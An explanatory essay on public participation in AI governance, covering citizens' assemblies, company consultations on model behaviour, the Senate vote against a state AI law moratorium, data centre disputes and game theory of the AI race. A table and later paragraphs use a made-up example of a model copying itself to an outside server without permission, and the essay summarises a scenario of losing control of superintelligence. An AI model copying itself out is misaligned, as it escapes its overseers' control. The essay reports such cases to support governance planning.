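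A more plausible criticism is that the insiders had nobody to defend what they had won. In 2017 Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency but still failed to repeal Barack Obama's health care law, partly because millions of people would have noticed losing their insurance. Hardly anyone would notice the loss of a rule about reporting safety tests. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it forms alliances with groups that have power of their own.

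That argument is about power rather than legitimacy, because people can accept a government's right to make a rule and still do nothing when the next government scraps it. A public campaign also might not have built enough support in time, since the order lasted only 15 months.

The British institute is evidence against the critics' argument. Experts and officials created it with almost no public involvement, and it outlasted the government that founded it. But it can't compel companies to do much, so few people have had a reason to attack it. The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

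In the EU, the parts of AI policy that the AI risk communities cared about most have held up better than some others. AlgoSoc reports that the European Commission decided to withdraw a proposed AI liability directive, which would have given people legal rights against harmful AI, and mentions rumours that the Commission would pause enforcement of the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by up to 16 months. Consumer and civil rights groups had campaigned for these protections, but companies had lobbied against them, and European leaders were worried about falling behind the United States and China. Organised support outside government was evidently not enough to keep the rules on schedule.

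### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a huge budget bill by a single vote. It contained a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The clause had received little public debate, and at least one member who voted for the bill admitted not having known it was there. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

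Of the AI policies described here, the ban comes closest to what critics of the deficit model predict. Politicians tried to settle an important question without much public discussion, many people objected, and the policy failed. Polls had found that most voters opposed the ban, and Leicht thought this had influenced senators.

But the vote count exaggerates the Senate's opposition to the ban. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter, that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. Blackburn then withdrew. Once it was clear that the ban would lose, even Cruz voted to remove it.

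Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected to Congress taking away their states' powers. Blackburn represents Tennessee, whose music industry had won a state law against AI imitations of artists' voices. These politicians were defending their own authority or their constituents' income, and might have done so even if the House had held months of hearings.

Supporters of the ban didn't need a low opinion of the public to support it either. They argued that 50 sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China. The vote therefore shows that public opposition can help defeat an AI policy, but it isn't good evidence that the deficit model was to blame.

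The victory was also incomplete, because in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Leading the Future, the industry's network of political funds, had launched that August, eight weeks after the Senate vote. According to Transformer, it says it has raised $140 million but has reported only a little over half of that. The timing suggests that increased industry spending may have been a response to public opposition as well as a cause of it.

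### Data centres

Local disputes over data centres are clearer evidence that secrecy causes resentment. Companies often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, so residents may not learn who wants to build until the plans are well advanced.

In Tucson, Arizona, officials spent months discussing a large data centre called Project Blue without telling residents which company would use it. Journalists then found a county document naming Amazon's cloud computing business. Crowds filled the public meetings, and in August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site, which would have given the data centre access to city water.

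The secrecy gave opponents a grievance and made it harder for officials to reassure them. But Tucson is in a desert, and residents would have worried about water and the price of electricity even if Amazon had announced its plans on the first day. The developer later proposed a version outside the city with air cooling, which would use much less water. The company might have chosen that design sooner if residents had been able to raise the issue of water at the start, which is an argument against the relevance claim as well as about legitimacy.

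A good way to separate these causes would be to compare data centres that officials kept secret with open ones of similar size, water use and effect on bills. If residents blocked many more of the secret ones, exclusion would be the likely reason. A comparison that ignored water use and bills would be misleading, because companies may be most secretive about the projects they expect people to dislike.

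### Hostility and violence

By 2026 many Americans were hostile to AI. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than they viewed ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Tech Policy Press notes that the news site Axios has called the mood an "AI hate wave", and adds that Americans have lost confidence in the federal government and the heads of big technology companies.

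Exclusion may have contributed to this distrust, but much of it is older than the AI boom. In Pew's regular surveys, the share of Americans who trust the federal government to do what is right most of the time has not risen above 30% since 2007. People also dislike AI for other reasons, including higher electricity bills, fake images and the fear of losing their jobs.

International comparisons don't fit the theory well either. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% in the United States. Few people would say that Chinese citizens have more control over AI policy than Americans do. Chinese respondents may be less willing to criticise something their government supports, and their economy has grown quickly alongside new technology. Still, people can evidently feel positive about AI without having much say over it.

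The attacks on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 are even weaker evidence. Transformer suggests the petrol bomb may have been a foreseeable result of AI safety specialists raising the alarm before they had built a broad movement. The man police arrested had reportedly written about existential risk from AI, and officers reportedly found a document listing the names and addresses of other AI executives. If those reports are right, the motive may have been a belief that AI would kill everyone. Someone with that belief might turn to violence even in a country with regular citizens' assemblies on AI.

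Police also arrested two people for allegedly shooting at the house within the next 48 hours, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

Many people online joked about the attack or praised it, which may be stronger evidence of public feeling. But similar jokes followed the killing of the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024, which was unrelated to AI regulation. Resentment of rich executives is a simpler explanation for both reactions. People who post jokes about an attack are also an unusual sample of the public.

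### What consultation costs

Consulting the public need not take long. The organisers of Britain's People's Panel on AI went from design to delivery in six weeks (Connected by Data, 2024). The facilitator had worried that this was too fast for proper deliberation, but found that the speed created momentum. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act, so a six-week process would hardly have delayed it. Delay is a stronger objection when a decision is urgent, such as whether to stop a company releasing a dangerous model next week.

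A national government can afford a citizens' convention or jury. The French convention cost more than €5 million. The British jurors who weighed accuracy against explanations received £18,000 in total, not counting staff and venues. By comparison, Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute an initial £100 million. Even a modest jury is a serious expense for a small charity or a county council.

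Public campaigning carries a risk that a jury doesn't, because an organisation that wants popular communicators will sometimes get ones it can't control. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to run its public engagement, then parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman regretted the words and said he had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

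It is difficult to gain legitimacy without risking some polarisation, because a jury with too little publicity to polarise people will reach few of them. Even in the Irish experiment, 34% of the people who had just read about an assembly could not correctly recall what it had recommended. Holding a referendum raised perceived fairness about twice as much as adding an assembly did. But a referendum on AI would bring party slogans and industry-funded advertising, which people who hold the tactical claim most want to avoid.

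## 2023 to 2026: public input to AI companies, and proposals for a real say

Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have asked ordinary people how their models should behave, though each company kept the final decision. By 2026, critics of this arrangement wanted the public to decide much bigger questions, including how fast anyone should develop the most powerful AI.

### OpenAI's grants

In May 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. One winning team had a chatbot interview Americans about how ChatGPT should respond in difficult cases, such as a girl asking for advice about an abortion. The team then asked them which of the values behind different answers they found wiser. Another team used AI to run small video discussions.

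OpenAI summed up the results in January 2024. The teams had found that opinions could change from one day to the next, and that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. OpenAI then set up a small team to work on public input. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who had advised the programme, complained in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, that it never came close to using OpenAI's reach.

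It had a successor in 2025, when OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to judge possible chatbot answers and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI changed some passages as a result. It rejected some of what people wanted, such as letting models write political messages for particular audiences, and gave its reasons. That is a better response than many governments give to a citizens' assembly, but OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which preferences to adopt.

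### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles. In the original method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit the principles, then learns to prefer answers that fit them better. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a new list.

The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software grouped people who had voted alike, and the organisers kept the statements with wide support in every group. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartial information and on meeting the needs of people with disabilities.

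Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own, keeping everything else the same.

| Test | Public's model compared with Anthropic's |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and general knowledge | About the same |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, as rated by people | About the same |
| Political opinions | About the same |
| Stereotypes in nine social categories | Less biased |

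The stereotype test gives a model a short story and a question that the story doesn't answer. For example, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a taxi with an app, and the question is which of them is bad with phones. An unbiased model answers that it can't tell.

Landemore takes the result as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. That is possible, but the experiment compared only two lists of principles, and Anthropic's staff might have got the same improvement by writing principles about impartiality themselves. The result still counts modestly against the relevance claim, because members of the public emphasised something that the company's experts had not.

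The organisers also kept only the principles that every group supported. This excluded the ones people disagreed about, where a company most needs to know whose values it is following. The Australian jury on health AI had the same problem.

Anthropic kept its own constitution instead of adopting the public's, but in 2024 it used one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to train its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a completely new constitution, which a small internal team had written with advice from outside experts and from Claude. Landemore objects that Anthropic did not consult the tens of millions of people who use Claude.

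### Who chooses the question?

Critics of these exercises complain that the sponsor decides what people discuss and doesn't have to respond to what they say. Some of these critics have worked with the companies. Alice Siu, whose lab at Stanford runs Meta's forums, complained in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that a few people behind closed doors usually decide how AI behaves. She was responding to a leak of Meta's internal guidelines, which had allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta had held two public forums on chatbots by then. The Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner on the constitution, wrote in its review of 2025 that "private defaults become global rules".

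Aviv Ovadya and colleagues have proposed a scale called Democracy Levels for judging how much power an organisation has handed to the public. At the lowest level, the organisation makes decisions alone. At the next, it consults the public but still decides. At higher levels, a public process can make binding decisions, and at the top it also controls which questions it considers.

OpenAI's grants, Anthropic's constitution and Meta's forums all belong near the bottom. The constitution is slightly unusual because the public's principles did govern a model, though only one Anthropic had built for research. A higher level isn't automatically better, since a badly briefed panel with binding powers could do more harm than a well-briefed one that can only advise.

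OpenAI's reply to the second complaint is that it never promised more. When it announced the grants, it said the experiments were not meant to be binding, at least for now. Companies can also point out that they are legally responsible for their products, and that courts would not excuse a company for a dangerous chatbot just because 1,000 people had voted for it.

This was a good defence of a first experiment. It is less convincing after three years, because there are options between ignoring the public and obeying it. A company could let participants choose some of the questions, and promise in advance to either adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. It would have to keep the promise, or the consultation could backfire, as happened in the Flemish experiment.

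### A global consultation in three stages

Landemore wants companies and governments to consult people about what AI is for, as well as how chatbots should behave. Her essay responds partly to "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed in July 2026. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. Landemore points out that society appears in the statement only as a beneficiary.

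She makes a similar criticism of "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, companies race to build superintelligence and may lose control of it. In her view, "AI 2027" treats the public as people whom elites must protect from catastrophe. Neither text discusses what people want from AI or how to find out.

The criticism correctly describes what is missing, but the omission is weak evidence of a deficit model. "AI 2027" is mainly a forecast, and predicting that leaders will ignore the public does not imply approving of it. In a democracy, the "policymakers" in the July statement also include elected officials. The signatories might support a citizens' assembly if somebody suggested one.

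Landemore's own plan has three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft "global constitution" within months, with separate results for regions that disagree.
2. People from different countries discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
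3. Citizens' assemblies meet in every country and region, ideally alongside referendums. A global assembly then approves, changes or replaces the draft.

Landemore would prefer to hold deliberations in person from the start, as Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) urged in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, but she fears there may not be time. If AI advances as fast as some people expect, the quick draft will at least exist, and if it doesn't, the slower stages can improve the draft.

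The technology for the first stage already works. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have around a billion monthly users, so they could reach far more people than any government.

But a billion users are not a fair sample of humanity, as Landemore acknowledges. Suppose that 70% of chatbot users want AI to advance quickly, compared with 40% of everyone else, and that one person in eight is a user. The true figure for the world is

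(1/8 × 70%) + (7/8 × 40%) = 44%,

but a consultation of users would report 70%, however many of them answered. A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would usually come within about three points of the truth.

Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions left out women, and that later generations corrected them instead of throwing them away. This is true, but women had to live under those constitutions for a long time first. An easier solution is for the companies to pay for random samples in each country, including people who have never used a chatbot. Random sampling would be harder than putting a question on a billion screens, but survey organisations already do it.

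The AI models that summarise the answers could introduce another bias. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with people in 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or more individualist than any society. She suggests using several models to check each other. That would catch some mistakes, but models from a handful of companies may well share the same biases. People in each region could also check the summary against a random selection of the original answers.

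### The stag hunt

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI models to improve more slowly, and promised independent evaluators the same sort of access to its systems as employees have. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within hours. Eleven days later, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that this would not stop the race.

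They describe a race among American companies within a race between the United States and China. The companies and their allies in government use the international race to justify the domestic one, arguing that any American slowdown might let China win.

Landemore and Tang think such a race over AI is more like a "stag hunt", named after a parable by Rousseau, than the prisoner's dilemma many people assume it to be. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust is useless, because a side would race even if it knew its rival was going to wait. In a stag hunt, a group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any one of them can catch a hare alone, but the stag will then escape. Everyone would rather share the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only for fear that somebody else will do so first. For AI, the stag is a slowdown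 long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

Grace's game from 2022 shows how much trust the hunters need. With a 50% chance of disaster if anyone builds, a side's best choice was to copy the other. Let q be the probability that the other side waits. Waiting is then better than building when

−10(1 − q) > −6(1 − q) − q,

which means that q must be above 80%. Trust is even harder to achieve in a larger group. If a lab has four rivals and the race restarts when any one of them cheats, being 90% sure of each rival is not enough, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is only 66%. The lab would have to be about 95% sure of each.

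Landemore and Tang therefore want to give the players assurance, which requires a way to verify that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators that the companies have promised could do some of the verification. But the companies would choose them and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government would have little reason to trust the results. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

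The argument depends on how dangerous the players think AI is. In Grace's game, if the chance of disaster is below 45%, building is the better choice whatever the other side does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and a perfectly honest witness would only confirm that everyone was racing. The payoffs are made up, but the pattern is general: people who think the danger is small have no reason to prefer cooperating. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, told the New York Post, "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely, and we are winning." Somebody who thinks like that wants the lead, so more assurance about China won't change their mind.

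An assembly also probably wouldn't make a good witness, because citizens chosen by lot can't tell whether a data centre is secretly training a forbidden model. They would have to rely on inspectors, and the Chinese and US governments would then care mainly about who the inspectors were. An assembly would be more useful for choosing the pace of AI development, because that depends on how much delay people will accept for a given reduction in risk.

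The assembly might not choose one pace for all AI. In an interview that month, Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets (SayIt, *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, 2026). Tang thought that tools such as translation should keep improving quickly, and that computing power should go to them rather than to systems that nobody understands.

### Which decisions suit an assembly?

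*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an August 2026 blog post, divides AI governance into four tasks. The examples below are made up.

| Task | Example | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting values | How much delay is a lower risk worth? | An assembly |
| Diagnosing an incident | How did a model copy itself to an outside server? | Specialists |
| Responding to an emergency | Should the company shut the model down tonight? | Officials, within limits that an assembly helped to set |
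| Reviewing the response | Did the officials stay within those limits? | An assembly |

The post keeps assemblies out of diagnosis because incidents need quick answers, the work takes specialised knowledge, and the details might be dangerous to share. None of these reasons implies that citizens are stupid. The division resembles the one Collins and Evans wanted between technical and political questions.

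For emergencies, the post proposes holding the public deliberation beforehand, so that officials can act within minutes and still follow rules that the public helped to make. An assembly might decide, for example, that officials may shut down any model that copies itself without permission, even if businesses lose money, but may not cut off a hospital's systems without a replacement.

This won't work for emergencies that nobody imagined, and AI may well produce some. The assembly could add a general rule for those cases, such as letting officials act for 72 hours before they need the legislature's approval.

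Later review has a different problem: hindsight. Assembly members who knew that a shutdown had proved unnecessary might judge officials as unfairly as people judged the city in the flood experiment Yudkowsky described. It would be better to ask members what they would have done, given only what the officials knew at the time, and then reveal the outcome.

The division also deals with much of the worry about dangerous information. An assembly that sets values needs to know that a model could help somebody make a virus, but it doesn't need the instructions. Reviewers may need more detail. British courts have handled a similar problem in some terrorism and official secrets trials by letting juries hear part of the evidence in closed session. This would be harder with an international assembly, since governments would not want to share secrets with citizens of rival countries.

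### Speed, enforcement and organised groups

Specialists often object that AI changes too fast for public deliberation. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, replies that deliberation may be a useful way to slow AI down just enough to reach safe and legitimate decisions. But an assembly slows AI down only if companies wait for its answer. Otherwise, they could release several new models while its members are still hearing from witnesses. The quickest panels take about six weeks, so a company that delayed a model for safety reasons could hold a panel without adding to the delay, if it planned ahead.

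Nobody could force a company or a country to obey a global AI constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners and governments still cite. She also suggests that countries that refused to take part could lose access to shared safety research or computer chips.

The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but the two main treaties that made it legally binding did not take effect until 1976. Landemore starts from the possibility that only a few years remain to act, so a norm that takes decades to gain force could come too late. Withholding chips would work faster, but only the few countries that control the supply can do it, and the United States, which is one of them, is unlikely to restrict its own access.

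The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the more basic objection that research on AI and democracy has concentrated too much on random selection and deliberation. It argues that researchers should look instead at lasting democratic publics and how they shape what people do together. Trade unions and political parties outlast a citizens' assembly, which meets for a few weekends, so they can punish a politician who later breaks a promise.

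The French climate convention, a citizens' assembly, had no means of making President Macron keep his word, whereas residents of Tucson stopped a data centre. But organised groups speak only for the people who join them. The public meetings in Britain's GM debate, for example, made opposition look much stronger than it was. An assembly can find out what a cross-section of people would want after hearing the arguments, and an organised group can make politicians act on it. In Ireland, campaigners for legal abortion had both an assembly's recommendation and a movement that could win a referendum.

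### What governments have promised

Ireland has more experience of national citizens' assemblies than almost any other country, and a committee of its parliament has twice asked for one on AI. RTÉ reports that the committee recommended an assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology in its first interim report, in December 2025, as one of 85 recommendations. The committee repeated the request in June 2026. James Geoghegan, its vice chair, argued in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI would change every part of the economy, and that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action".

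A committee can't set up an assembly by itself, because that takes resolutions of the houses of parliament, as the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, explained in Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). In October 2026 the government planned a cabinet committee on AI instead, chaired by Martin. Martin also announced a forum on AI's effects at work and urged critics to focus on the positives, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). In November, nearly a year after the first request, Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly, this time on the technology's trade-offs, as The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026) reports. The idea has a chance because Geoghegan's party is in the governing coalition.

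*Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, from the University of Edinburgh's Edinburgh Futures Institute, describes a one-day event at which 99 people from government, the health service, business, universities and the wider public discussed AI policy. The resulting report recommended that the UK government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. Most participants attended as stakeholders, so their support for an assembly doesn't show that a random group of Scots would want one.

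The Scottish government's plans rely more on specialists. ITPro's *Scottish government sets out AI plans for the next five years* reports that an independent expert board will advise on its AI strategy. In November 2026, after a protest in Edinburgh that drew 6,000 people, the minister Hannah Mary Goodlad gave a speech about winning public support. *We need to take the public with us on AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that she said the government must communicate the benefits of AI and that misinformation had created real concern. That is close to the persuasion claim. But Goodlad also called people's concerns rightful and said that the government should listen to them. She promised that communities with data centres would benefit, which the government would have no reason to offer if it only wanted to correct mistakes.

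Landemore considers the United Nations the natural body to convene a global assembly. The UN has begun a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign by civil society groups, wants the dialogue to include community assemblies and global citizen deliberation. In July 2026 the campaign launched its plans in Geneva and published recommendations for the next dialogue. By September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. Its dozens of supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, but their support doesn't commit any government to listen.

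More has happened at the local level in the United States. Besides the assembly in Snohomish County, Tech Policy Press mentions Engaged California, a state programme for online public discussion, and panels on AI in Utah.

### Washington and the laboratories

The public had very little part in national AI policy in the United States in the autumn of 2026. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, describes a few weeks in which President Trump threatened AI companies with prosecution if they tried to slow development, then invited their leaders to the White House to sign a voluntary accord that allows the companies to meet and agree on safety standards. The next morning, the FTC revealed that it was investigating several of the companies. Austin complains that the administration decided all this without a public vote or a transparent process.

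The companies' own plans do no better on this point. Amodei spoke of "democratic coordination" on safety limits, but Anthropic and OpenAI's firm promise was to give expert evaluators access. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also creating the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. They say they modelled it on the American finance industry's self-regulator, but Austin points out that a government agency supervises that body, while nobody will supervise the new one.

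A law would at least involve the public through Congress, whose elected members would have to debate and vote on it. Austin blames gridlock in Congress for leaving the companies to write their own rules. An ordinary bill can be democratic without a citizens' assembly, but legislators hear from AI companies far more often than from people who have spent four days weighing both sides.

Altman has said that people should "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI can offer. Running an AI company gives nobody special authority to judge that trade-off for everyone else. Austin thinks the vast majority of people would refuse, and cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The poll question is better than most because it mentions a drawback, but it doesn't say how much slower development would be. *Citizens'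 Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) observes that polls give only a broad idea of how people judge different proposals. An assembly could ask its members how many months of delay they would accept, and what they would want in return.
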